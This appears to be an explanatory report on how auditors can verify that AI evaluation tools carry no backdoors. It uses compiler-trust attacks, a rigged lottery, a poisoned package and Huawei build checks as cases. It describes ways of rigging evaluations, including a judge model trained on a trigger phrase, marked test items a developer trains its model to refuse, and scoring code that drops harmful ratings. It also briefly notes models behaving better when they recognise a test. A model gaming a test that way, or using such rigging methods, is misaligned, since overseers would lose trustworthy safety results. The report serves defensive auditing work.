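# Verifying that third-party AI evaluation tools contain no hidden backdoors

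## What an evaluation tool consists of and where a backdoor can sit

An AI evaluation tests a model and produces a verdict, for example that the model refuses dangerous requests reliably enough for release. The evaluation tool consists of everything used to reach that verdict: the test items, the program that runs them, the scoring rules, any second model that does the scoring, and the underlying software and hardware. Whoever built one of these parts could have hidden a backdoor in it that changes the verdict for a chosen model. Ruling out backdoors is separate from judging whether the test is well designed, because a backdoor can make even a well-designed test's results worthless.

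The model developer is the party whose model is being tested. The auditor is the party that must rely on the result, perhaps a government institute, an assurance firm or a large customer. A builder is anyone who wrote, trained, compiled or supplied any part of the tool. A tool can have hundreds of builders, many of whom do not know that their work is used in an AI audit. The roles can overlap. For example, a model developer that lends the auditor its own test software is also a builder, and has an obvious interest in the result.

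In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for third-party audits of the leading AI companies based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and define four levels of assurance for them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company under audit. They consider the upper two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A rigged evaluation tool could deceive an auditor, whether the company or someone else rigged it.

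### A worked example

Suppose an outside firm supplies an auditor with a tool that sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a model. A second language model, called the judge model, rates each reply harmful or harmless. The model under test passes if the judge rates fewer than 20 replies harmful.

The model actually answers 60 of the requests harmfully, so a tool without a backdoor fails it by a wide margin. To produce a pass, a backdoor must hide at least 41 of those answers, leaving 19. Those 41 are more than two thirds of the harmful answers but only 4.1 per cent of all the scores. The other 959 scores can all be correct, and an auditor who checks a handful of scores may well see nothing wrong.

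### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden behaviour that makes the tool give a wrong result, or leak a secret, under conditions its builder chose. The input or circumstance that activates it, called the trigger, could be a model's name, a date, a rare phrase in an answer or the network address of a particular auditor. The tool otherwise works as advertised, so a backdoor is much harder to notice than crude sabotage.

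The most obvious use of a backdoor is a false pass, which lets a developer release or sell a model that should have failed. A false fail could serve a competitor or a rival state, and it may take less work, because a model with 12 harmful answers fails the example test if the tool adds eight more. A backdoor can also leak the test set or the tool's access to the model, both of which are worth stealing. A developer who obtains the 1,000 requests in advance can train its model to refuse exactly those. The model will then pass even when tested with a tool that has no backdoor, but the result won't show how it handles other harmful requests.

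An accidental bug can do the same damage as a backdoor. If the scoring code counts every unreadable reply from the judge as harmless, it may miss 41 harmful answers without anyone having intended it. The code does not show intent, and a skilled builder would make a backdoor look like a mistake. However, a bug usually affects results regardless of whose model is being tested, so an error that changes only one developer's results is more suspicious. An auditor who finds a bug can repair the tool and repeat the test, but a backdoor gives the auditor reason to doubt everything else from the same builder.

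Some wrong verdicts have causes outside the tool. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The tool then records the model's behaviour accurately, so checking the tool will not help. A developer may also feed false evidence to a tool that has no backdoor, and the tool will score that evidence as if it were real. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers as targets, then trained detectors to tell real responses from swapped ones, and found that the detectors' performance depended on access to the model's internal layers.

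### The parts, and who could tamper with each

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists compilers, datasets, code and model weights among the components of an AI system. An evaluation tool has much the same components and the same range of builders.

Anyone who writes or stores the test items can determine the result without changing any software. Replacing 41 of the 60 requests that draw harmful answers with requests that the model refuses is enough. This requires advance knowledge of where the model fails, which a builder working with the developer would have. A subtler method keeps the wording and adds a mark, such as odd spacing, that the developer has trained its model to recognise and refuse. The items can also leak without a backdoor. Inspecting the software would not reveal, for example, that an item writer had emailed a copy to a friend at the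 developer.

The running program sends each request to the model and stores the reply. Its programmers, and anyone else who can change its code, can improve a chosen model's results in many ways. The program could attach a hidden instruction to each request to be careful. It could ask again whenever the first answer was harmful, log harmful answers as connection errors, or send the requests to a safer model under the same name. The running program also holds both the test items and the credentials for reaching the model, so it is the best place from which to leak either.

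Scoring code is often the shortest part of the tool and the easiest place to produce a false verdict. It turns the judge's replies into a count and compares it with the threshold of 20. A single condition that skips certain replies can remove 41 harmful ratings, or add eight to a competitor's score.

The judge model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set by training that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The people who trained the judge could have taught it to call any answer containing a certain phrase harmless. The developer of the model being evaluated would then only have to teach that model the phrase. Experimenters have already trained judge models of their own to respond to a phrase in this way. Somebody who slipped examples into the judge's training data might achieve the same. If the judge runs on another company's servers, that company can replace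 it between audits.

Imported packages are code that programmers download from public collections, and most packages import others. A package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so the maintainer of a small text-formatting package could use it to read the test items or change the scores. Few maintainers have any interest in AI audits, but an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account might.

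The compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine executes. An attacker who alters it can make it insert instructions that appear in no file a reviewer will read. Altering a compiler would be a lot of work just to subvert one audit, but the altered compiler would affect every program built with it.

An evaluation tool also depends on the operating system, the chips and whoever owns the machine. Goyal and colleagues note that AI companies resist giving outsiders access to their models because they fear for their trade secrets. An evaluation may therefore take place on the developer's own computers, where the developer can read the test items from the machine's memory or rewrite the result file after the program has finished. If the test takes place at the auditor's premises instead, the developer has to trust that the tool will not copy the model.

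### Comparing files, and how much an auditor may see

Programmers write and reviewers read source code, but the computer usually runs a different file, either an executable that a compiler produced from the source or a package that somebody assembled and uploaded. That file can contain a backdoor even if a reviewer has approved every line of the source.

Auditors compare hashes to check whether two files are the same. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file is a single page or a large model. Two people who compute the same SHA-256 hash can assume they have the same file, but the match doesn't show that the file is safe, because a backdoored file has a valid hash too. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key, or someone who stole the key, approved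 the file.

How much an auditor can check beyond this depends on access. Goyal and colleagues treat access to a model as a scale. At the black-box end, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Further along, the auditor also sees the numerical scores behind each output, then the model's internal layers one by one, until all of them are open at the white-box end. The same terms apply to the tool. An auditor with black-box access to the example tool can submit answers and see the verdicts, while one with white-box access can also read its source, its build instructions and the judge's weights. An auditor may have one kind of access to the model and another to the tool, so a report that mentions only "white-box access" doesn't give readers enough information.

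### The lottery machines that passed review

The best-documented backdoor in a machine that an outside firm had checked comes from American lotteries. Eddie Tipton was information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for 33 states, and wrote the software for the number-drawing computers it sold to Wisconsin. According to Forgrave in *The Big Read*, the machines were meant to measure radiation in the surrounding air with a Geiger counter, turn the reading into a random starting number called a seed, and use a standard formula to turn the seed into the winning numbers.

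Tipton altered one library file, a piece of code that the main program loads much as an evaluation tool loads a package. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the altered file diverted the program when a drawing took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. The program then built its seeds from facts Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers. For one Iowa drawing, this cut the possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred, according to Forgrave. Tipton could list them in advance by setting a test computer's clock to the date of the draw and running the program repeatedly.

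Four Wisconsin drawings between December 2007 and December 2010 met the conditions. The state held two drawings a week, or more than 300 over that period, so the code acted in a little over one per cent of them. A consultant recreated the four dates on the original machines, and they produced exactly the numbers drawn on the real evenings, which is very strong evidence that the code had acted.

Fox News reported from the court filings that a lottery security firm had reviewed the generator and verified it as legitimate before the unauthorised code was added. The forensic comparison in the complaint supports this, because the altered file on the machines was not the one the association had submitted for outside verification. The review of the submitted file may have been entirely sound. Physical security would not have prevented the tampering either. According to CBS 58's *Wisconsin Lottery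 Investigating December 2007 Megabucks Lottery Draw*, the Wisconsin Lottery said in 2015 that its drawing machines had no network connection and stood in sealed cases in a locked room, and that an accountant witnessed every drawing. These measures protect against intruders, but Tipton was one of the people who delivered and updated the machines.

How he made the swap is less certain. His friend Robert Rhodes, who collected the Wisconsin jackpot, told investigators that Tipton had compiled the code in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and had then substituted his own file with the same size and checksum. A checksum is a fingerprint too, but the simpler kinds guard only against accidental damage, and a programmer can craft a second file that matches. Nobody has published a way to do that with SHA-256. Rhodes was a defendant himself, recalling Tipton's boast under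 an agreement with prosecutors, so his account deserves some caution. But it is technically plausible, and an auditor who relied on a weak checksum could not detect such a swap.

Tipton was caught because former colleagues recognised his voice in a filling-station video of a man buying the winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot. No test of the machines had exposed him. An Iowa jury convicted him in 2015 after prosecutors argued that he had used a thumb drive to install self-erasing software, a theory that later proved wrong. Investigators found the real mechanism only in January 2016, more than ten years after the first rigged draw, because Wisconsin had kept its old machines in storage. Computers that Tipton had worked on elsewhere were gone or had blank disks. He later pleaded guilty to theft by fraud and computer crime in a deal that also covered Colorado and Iowa, according to Kiowa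 County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*.

A similar design in the worked example would be a scoring library that miscounts for only one model, and only during the week of that model's official test.

### A poisoned package in 2026

The second case, which involved the Python package LiteLLM, needed no insider. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface, which is convenient for putting the same questions to several models. An evaluation tool that reaches its models through LiteLLM passes every request and reply through the package.

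On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers download packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a program for finding security holes. An exposed access token let the attackers publish under the project's name. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the versions were available for two hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The malicious code collected passwords, keys and files and sent them to the attackers. The discovery was again partly luck, because, according to the security firm Integrity360, a mistake in the malware crashed the system of the researchers who first noticed it.

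These attackers wanted credentials, and there is no sign that they altered any evaluation result. In the terms above, this was a leak, and the keys stolen from an auditor's machine could include keys to the model under test. The same access would have let the attackers edit the model's replies before they reached the judge. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats the incident as a case where the distributed package no longer matched the project's source code, so a reviewer who read only the source would have missed it.

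PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were of whatever version was newest at the time. It advises developers to keep a lock file, which fixes the version and hash of every package, so that a new release is not installed without their noticing. An auditor with an older lock file would have avoided the malicious version, but one who created the file during those two and a half hours would have fixed that version and its hash in place. PyPI therefore also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release.

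### No known case in AI evaluation, and many users per tool

No deliberately backdoored AI evaluation tool appears to be on the public record, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Tipton's code went undetected for a decade in machines that handled millions of dollars, and a backdoor that produced a single false pass would leave no obvious victim, such as a player with an unpaid jackpot, to complain.

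A backdoor can do more damage when many parties use the same tool. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes as an example of collaboration between states, and warns that rivals who build infrastructure together could plant backdoors in it. National institutes have since run wider joint exercises, using tools such as Inspect, which the British institute publishes, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both are open source, so any participant can read their code. But if ten institutes get the same result from one program, that is much weaker confirmation than the same result from ten separate programs, because a hidden fault in the shared code would mislead all ten institutes.

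### The claim to verify

"The tool has no backdoor" is too vague to test. An auditor does better to write down, before starting, a claim that evidence could support or refute. For the worked example it would name the date, the model and the number of replies that the judge rated harmful, and it would then assert four things:

1. The right program ran. The program, packages, judge weights and test items on the machine had the hashes that the claim lists.
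2. The program does what its source says. The executable contains nothing that the source code does not account for.
3. The trained parts are clean. No trigger in the judge model changes its ratings.
4. Nobody altered the output. The figure in the report is the figure that the program computed.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. Tipton's swap defeated the first, but the review of the original file remained valid. In the LiteLLM case, the second failed because the package's contents no longer matched its source, yet an auditor who recorded the bad version's hash would still have satisfied the first. The second also requires that someone competent has read the source, since a program can match its source exactly and still have a backdoor if the source contains one. The lottery has no parallel for the third because a number generator has no trained parts. The fourth concerns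 what happens after the program finishes, when someone can change a 60 to a 19 with one edit to the results file.

The claim should include the hashes and the date because tools change. If a firm updates its judge model in March, its tool is no longer the one the auditor examined in February, even if the name and web page are the same.

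## Checking that the program that runs matches the source code

An auditor who has read every line of an evaluation tool's source code still has to check how that code became the executable that runs. A compiler does most of this conversion, and security researchers have known for more than fifty years that a compiler can add a backdoor that appears in no source file, including the compiler's own.

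### Thompson's compiler

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the problem in 1974, when they evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so each new version was compiled with an older one. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) quotes their warning that a trap door, their word for a backdoor, could therefore survive even if the compiler was recompiled. They thought such a trap door was more complex than others but "quite practical to implement".

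Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, carried out the attack and described it in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed the Unix C compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a hidden way for him to log in with full control of the machine. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this change, and recompiling from clean source would have removed it. Thompson therefore added code that recognised the compiler's own source and put both additions into the new compiler. He compiled this version once and then deleted his additions from the source, but anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered executable got a compiler that contained both additions. He also altered the disassembler, a program that displays machine instructions in readable form, so that it hid the extra code.

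Thompson tried the compiler on another group at Bell Labs. According to his later account, a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth and tinkered until the self-copying broke. Thompson was not sure they ever realised what was happening. Wheeler uses this account in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* to correct the usual story that the group never noticed.

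Attackers have since used simpler versions of this attack. A virus discovered in 2009 infected compilers for the language Delphi, and through them every program they compiled. In 2015, app developers installed a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, that added malicious code to the apps they built. The security firm FireEye estimated that it infected more than 4,000 apps.

Compiling everything from source on one's own machine does not help if the compiler is already corrupt. Many evaluation tools are written in Python, which needs no separate compilation step, but they face the same risk because somebody had to compile the Python interpreter. However, a corrupt compiler is less likely than a swapped file or a poisoned package, both of which an ordinary rebuild can catch.

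### Rebuilding the tool from source

The auditor works in this order:

1. Pin every dependency by hash in a lock file, including the packages that other packages import. The auditor records the compiler, the interpreter and the operating system in the same way.
2. Rebuild from source on the auditor's own machine. The source comes from each project's public repository where there is one, and the machine stays offline during the build so that nothing unlisted can enter.
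3. Compare the result with the builder's file, bit for bit.
4. Trace every difference to its cause.

It matters whose machine compiles the code. By Rhodes's account, the lottery's auditor only watched Tipton compile it. An auditor who had compiled the same source independently could have compared the result with the file on the lottery machines. Comparing the poisoned LiteLLM package with a rebuild from source would have exposed the tampering too.

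The comparison works only if the build is reproducible. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. Many builds fail this test for mundane reasons, such as writing the current time or the name of the build folder into the file. Levsen lists timestamps six times among the common causes, followed by build paths and "all the rest", and notes that there might be backdoors among them.

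That note is a good reason not to accept small differences without checking them. If a file differs from its rebuild in 300 places and 299 of them are dates, a reviewer could easily miss the one that matters. It is safer to keep the date and folder name constant and rebuild until no differences remain. If that fails, the program diffoscope can unpack the two files and show where they differ in readable form.

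### How far Debian has got

Debian is one of the major Linux distributions, and the official Python container images use it, so an evaluation tool may well run on top of it. The Reproducible Builds (2026) project, which has worked with Debian for more than a decade, wants several independent parties to be able to agree on whether anyone has tampered with a build. Its rebuilding service takes the packages that Debian actually distributes, recreates the recorded conditions of the original build, and compares the results. Levsen gave these figures in May 2026:

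| Part of Debian | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Next release, packages for any machine | 98.3% | 419 |
| Next release, packages for ordinary PCs and servers | 97.2% | 512 |
| Current release, packages for any machine | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| Current release, packages for ordinary PCs and servers | 95.6% | 803 |
| Current release, security updates for ordinary PCs and servers | 82.7% | 15 |

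An auditor would normally use the current release with its security updates, whose figures are worse than those for the release still in preparation. But the audit only has to cover the packages on one machine. Debian users can install a small program that lists the unreproduced packages on their system. In Levsen's example, it found 60 out of 2,268. An auditor could remove some of those and examine the rest.

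The figures should improve. Debian's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and holds back an existing package that has stopped being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that already failed may stay for now. Levsen regards the last few per cent as more a political decision than a technical problem.

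Levsen also points out that reproducible builds don't make insecure software secure. He asks other people to run rebuilding services so that users don't have to rely on him alone. More services would help against a dishonest or hacked rebuilder, but not against Thompson's attack if they all used the same corrupt compiler, because they would all produce the same backdoored file, with the same hash.

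### Diverse double-compiling

In a very short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer proposed a way to detect a corrupt compiler. Wheeler worked it out in detail, proved it formally and named it diverse double-compiling.

The simplest case is a compiler that compiles itself. Call its source code S and the executable the auditor received A. The auditor also needs another compiler, T, from different people. T can be slow and have few features, as long as it can compile S. In the steps below, compile(S, T) means the result of compiling S with T.

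1. As a control, compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the auditor probably has the wrong build settings and should sort those out first.
2. Compile S with T. This gives a new compiler, B = compile(S, T).
3. Compile S again, this time with B. This gives C = compile(S, B).
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B's machine instructions will differ from A's, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But B is a translation of S, so it should behave as S prescribes. If A is also a faithful translation of S, the two programs behave identically and should produce the same output when they compile S. The control showed that A's output is a copy of A, so B's output, C, should also be identical to A.

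If A contains Thompson's additions, the control still succeeds, because A copies them into any compiler it builds from S. T doesn't insert them, so neither B nor C contains them. C therefore doesn't match A, and the auditor can see exactly where the two files differ.

People often miss that the method never compares A and B, which do differ. When the security writer Bruce Schneier explained the method in 2006, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, several readers objected that two compilers never produce identical files.

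In many cases, a different compiler, the parent, produced A. The auditor then compiles the parent's source, P, with T and uses the result to compile S, so C = compile(S, compile(P, T)). Somebody has to read both P and S.

### What the method assumes, and what happened when Wheeler tried it

The parent compiler must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A compiler that makes random choices may not meet this requirement, although its users can often set the random numbers in advance. T must be able to compile the parent's source and must interpret the language as that source expects. T, the machine and the comparison program must not be subverted in the same way as A. T may be malicious in other ways, because a backdoor that affected the two compilations differently would cause a mismatch, which the auditor would investigate.

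The auditor must also make sure that the file being compared is the one that runs. Wheeler warns that a subverted machine could provide a clean copy for inspection while running a different version. He suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its disk.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. With the Tiny C Compiler, the first comparison failed, and after much effort he found two causes, neither malicious. The compiler mishandled certain 8-bit numbers, and it stored 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without clearing the two spare bytes. Once he had worked around both problems, the files matched. The method is sensitive enough to detect ordinary bugs, which is useful to compiler writers but means that auditors should expect false alarms.

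Two of the others were small compilers for the language Lisp, one correct and one that a researcher had corrupted to tamper with a login program. Both could reproduce themselves, so the control alone would not have caught the corrupted one. The result of double-compiling matched the correct compiler but differed from the corrupted one, and the differences showed code that looked for the login program.

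The fourth was the C compiler in GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, with Intel's compiler as T. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the copy that came with the Fedora distribution, but Fedora had not kept enough information about how it built that copy. Wheeler therefore built a new copy of GCC from source and successfully checked that. This shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not verify the copies that Fedora's users were running.

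Other people have since used the method on the C compiler in GNU Mes, a small program intended as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. They got identical files on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the three checks used versions of the same compiler.

An auditor of AI models would rarely need to check the compiler personally. Anyone with the compiler's source can check it after its release and publish the hash of the executable that passed. The auditor can then use that executable for the rebuild.

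A match proves that the source code represents the executable, but not that the source is harmless. In 2003 somebody tried to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel with two lines of source that used a single equals sign where a reader would expect a double one. The developers caught the change, but a kernel with those lines could have passed every test described so far. Somebody still has to read the source, but rebuilding the program spares the auditor from reading its machine instructions, which is close to impossible for a large program.

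### The argument over "fully"

Wheeler's title says that the method "fully" counters Thompson's attack. In a 2013 exchange on the Linux news site LWN, a commenter called paulj praised the technique but objected to that word. Compiler engineers move between employers and try out one another's software, so the same person may have subverted two compilers that look independent. On this view, the auditor has only replaced trust in one compiler with trust in several. paulj also asked why, if the attack is fully countered, there is still a question of how much checking is enough.

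Wheeler (2013), in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*, argued that an attacker would have to subvert every compiler used in the check in the same way. The defender chooses the second compiler, can do so after the attacker has acted, and could even write one for the purpose, since it only has to compile a single program. Wheeler sees the problem Thompson raised as the lack of a practical way to check a compiler independently, rather than the need to trust others, and holds that such a way now exists.

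The timing argument is strong because someone who corrupted a compiler five years ago could not know which other compiler an auditor would use today. But the auditor may have few compilers to choose from. Wheeler found that Intel's compiler could not readily compile three newer versions of GCC, so he tested an old one. If only two or three existing compilers can do the job, a well-funded attacker might try to corrupt them all. The word "Fully" in the title of Wheeler's dissertation therefore seems too strong for any single check, though he has since explained that he also needed a word to distinguish the dissertation from his earlier paper, which covered only compilers that compile themselves. An auditor's report should say which second compiler the check used and who wrote it.

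### Britain's attempt with Huawei

Everything so far assumes that the builder supplies source code that can be rebuilt. The British government spent years trying to get such code from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, whose equipment was in the country's phone networks. The work took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, which Huawei's British subsidiary owned. *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (Gilmore, 2020) describes a security-cleared team of 50 with full access to Huawei's source code. An oversight board with members from government and the telecoms industry reported on the centre every year.

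Access to the source was not enough. As Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains, Huawei could in principle have given the centre a clean version to review and installed a backdoored one in the networks. The board's reports describe the attempt to rule this out:

- **2018.** The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have repeatable builds. The evaluation centre would then routinely show that the installed executable matched the source it held. According to ITPro's *UK gov*, Huawei had not yet made the necessary changes part of its wider development process, and the board could offer only "limited assurance" that the products were safe.
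- **2019.** The centre still could not routinely confirm that the products it tested were the ones in British networks. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) lists some of the reasons: Huawei built its software on unclean virtual machines, installed unnecessary or duplicate tools on them, and managed source code poorly across its teams. The board's advisers even had limited confidence that Huawei itself understood what went into any given build, according to BetaNews.
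- **2021.** The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded progress on matching executables to source during 2020, in line with expectations. It saw no overall improvement that year towards the software quality that the government expected.

These engineering failures don't show that Huawei hid anything. But they would have made a deliberate backdoor hard to find, because mismatches were so common that another one wouldn't have been evidence of tampering. The centre had the source code, expert staff and government backing, but it still depended on Huawei to fix the build process. An AI auditor should therefore insist on a reproducible build before agreeing to use a tool, while the supplier still wants the business. This is a modest demand, because an evaluation tool is far smaller than the software in a phone network.

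### The worked example after a rebuild

In the worked example, the auditor asks the outside firm for the source code, the lock file and the build instructions. The test items, the scoring rules and the firm's own Python files are text, so the file a reviewer reads can be the file that runs. Comparing hashes is enough to check these files, except that Python keeps compiled copies of source files to save time and may run an old copy instead of the source. The auditor should delete those copies and let Python make new ones.

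Packages with compiled parts need to be rebuilt from source. Suppose the tool has 200 packages, and 188 match at the first attempt. Nine of the other twelve differ only in dates and folder names, and they match after a second build using the original dates and names. The auditor can then study the last three, replace them or ask the firm to do without them. Some software cannot be rebuilt, such as the closed-source parts of Nvidia's libraries for running models on its chips. For those parts, the auditor can record a hash and name the supplier that the result depends on.

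Suppose the firm hid code that drops 41 harmful ratings. If the code is in a compiled package but not in the source, the package rebuilt from the source will differ from the firm's, and the auditor will find the code. If the code is in the source, every file will match, and only a careful reader of the source can catch it. If the test runs on the model developer's computers, the auditor also needs evidence that those computers loaded the matching files, which hardware attestation is meant to supply.

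None of this work covers the judge model, because its weights have no readable source to compare them with. A hash shows only that the judge is the one named in the claim. The closest equivalent to a rebuild would be retraining the judge from the same data, which would cost as much as the original training. It probably wouldn't produce identical weights either, because small differences in the order of calculations on graphics chips change the result. Even if the auditor matched every executable in the tool to its source, the judge could still return a count of 19 because its trainers had trained it to overlook the other 41.

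## Testing the tool and re-scoring its results

An auditor who cannot read the judge's weights can still test the tool from the outside. The auditor can search for the trigger by feeding the tool inputs until one sets off the backdoor, or wait until the tool has tested the model and then check its ratings. Checking the ratings is much easier, and it works whether the backdoor is in the source code, the compiler or the judge's training.

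### Searching for the trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of the inputs that the auditor might try. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger at least once, that second figure can be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests, rounded up:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

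A trigger that appears in one per cent of inputs takes 299 tests, and one that appears in 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. If the trigger is a secret string of eight characters from an alphabet of 32, there are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion. The auditor would need about 3.3 trillion random tests to find this 40-bit trigger, which would take more than a century at 1,000 tests a second. Testing without repeats would still take about a trillion tests. The builder can make the search 32 times longer by adding one character.

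The value of p also depends on how the auditor chooses the tests. If the trigger is a model's name, tests under any other name will never activate it. Tipton's lottery code acted only on certain evenings. A random clock setting would have met its conditions about once in 2,555 tries, so testing roughly 7,650 random settings would have given a 95 per cent chance of reaching the rigged code. A tester who used only the current date could have gone months without reaching it.

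A test that reached the code would not have been enough, because the rigged numbers looked like any other lottery numbers. The tester would have had to repeat the same draw many times and notice that results recurred. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) mentions this general weakness of testing, which works only on inputs for which the tester already knows the right answer.

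Engineers face a similar problem even without an adversary. At NASA, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing when lives depend on the software. A builder who hides a trigger can make it far rarer than an accidental fault. Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible search will find certain triggers in trained models.

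Testing is still worth a day's work. The auditor can try the obvious triggers by setting the clock to the date of the official test, using the real model's name and running the tool from the real network address. This catches common faults and carelessly hidden backdoors, but even thousands of clean tests are almost no evidence against a well-hidden one.

### Re-scoring a random sample

A backdoor that changes a verdict has to change some of the ratings behind it. In the worked example, the 41 harmful answers that the tool hides are still in the records after the test, and a person who reads one can see that it is harmful.

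Suppose that trusted people re-score 100 of the 1,000 answers, drawn at random after the run. The first hidden answer has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being outside the sample. If it is outside, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on down to 860 in 960 for the forty-first. The chance that all 41 escape is the product:

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (860/960) ≈ 0.012

The sample therefore has about a 98.8 per cent chance of including at least one hidden answer. This probability hardly depends on the size of the test. If the tool had scored 100,000 answers and hidden the same 4.1 per cent, a sample of 100 would still include at least one about 98.5 per cent of the time.

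Finding one wrong rating does not prove much, however, because judge models also make honest mistakes. Call it a miss when the tool rates an answer harmless and people rate it harmful. Suppose that without a backdoor the judge would miss ten of the 60 harmful answers and wrongly flag ten harmless ones, so that its total is still 60. The backdoor then hides 41 of the 50 harmful answers that the judge would have caught. That makes 51 misses in 1,000 answers instead of ten, and the auditor has to tell these two cases apart from a sample. The same kind of calculation gives the following figures:

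| Answers re-scored | Expected misses, no backdoor | Expected misses, backdoor | Suspicious number of misses | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 4 or more | 1.2% | 77% |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 6 or more | 0.6% | 96% |
| 300 | 3 | 15 | 8 or more | 0.2% | 99.5% |

A sample of 100 answers almost always includes at least one hidden answer, but nearly a quarter of the time it includes too few to distinguish from honest error. A sample of 200 is usually enough, and reading it takes about 17 hours at five minutes per answer.

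The auditor can also ignore the judge and use the sample to check the verdict directly. If the model had really given 19 harmful answers, people checking a sample of 200 would expect to find about four, but they will find about 12. This is good reason to reject the pass, whatever the judge's usual error rate and whatever caused the error.

Re-scoring is much weaker when the true result is close to the threshold. A model with 22 harmful answers would pass if the tool hid just three of them. A sample of 100 has only a 27 per cent chance of including any of the three, and three extra misses would look like ordinary error. People would have to re-score about 630 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one, so for a close result the auditor may as well re-score all 1,000. A false fail takes less work to check. If a competitor's model fails with exactly 20 harmful ratings, people need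 to read only those 20 answers.

### What re-scoring needs

The order of the steps matters, because a builder who knows which answers people will check can leave those ratings correct:

1. The tool finishes its run and hands over a record of every request, reply and rating.
2. The auditor computes a hash of the record and gives it to all parties, so that nobody can change an entry afterwards without the others noticing.
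3. The auditor draws the sample. Rolling a ten-sided die three times gives a number from 000 to 999, and nobody can predict it. After the lottery case, it would be unwise to use a random-number program that the builder supplied.
4. People rate the sampled answers without seeing the tool's ratings.

The records must include a reply to every request or explain why there is none. If the program sent 1,000 requests and logged 41 harmful answers as connection errors, checking a sample of the other 959 would not reveal the problem.

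The tool's records must also be true, which is harder to ensure because the running program writes them. If the program repeated each request until it got a harmless answer and stored only that one, people who re-scored the stored answers would agree with every rating. McConnell and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary software, where a program might tamper with its input, so whoever checks the output should keep a private copy of the input. An auditor can do this by placing a simple relay between the tool and the model to record the traffic independently. Anyone who controls the model's end of the connection could still send the requests to a safer model, and the relay would record that model's replies.

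The re-scorers must be able to judge answers accurately. Deciding whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon takes a chemist, and experts disagree about borderline cases. Suppose the re-scorers wrongly call two per cent of harmless answers harmful. In a sample of 200, that adds nearly four apparent misses to the two expected from an honest judge, so an honest tool would look suspicious about half the time. Two people should therefore rate each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them should work for the builder or the model developer.

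### Known-answer and blinded tests

The table above takes the judge's honest error rate as known, but a dishonest builder has a reason to exaggerate it. If everyone believes the judge misses most harmful answers, 51 misses won't surprise anybody. The auditor should therefore measure the rate itself with known-answer tests, in which the tool scores material whose correct score the auditor already knows.

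One way to test the tool is to plant failings for it to find. The auditor can train a model to answer certain requests harmfully, or write a small program that stands in for a model and returns prepared answers. If 60 of its 1,000 answers are harmful, the tool should report about 60. The auditor should also submit a model known to be safe, such as one that refuses everything. A tool that reports 20 harmful answers for that model is either broken or rigged to fail it.

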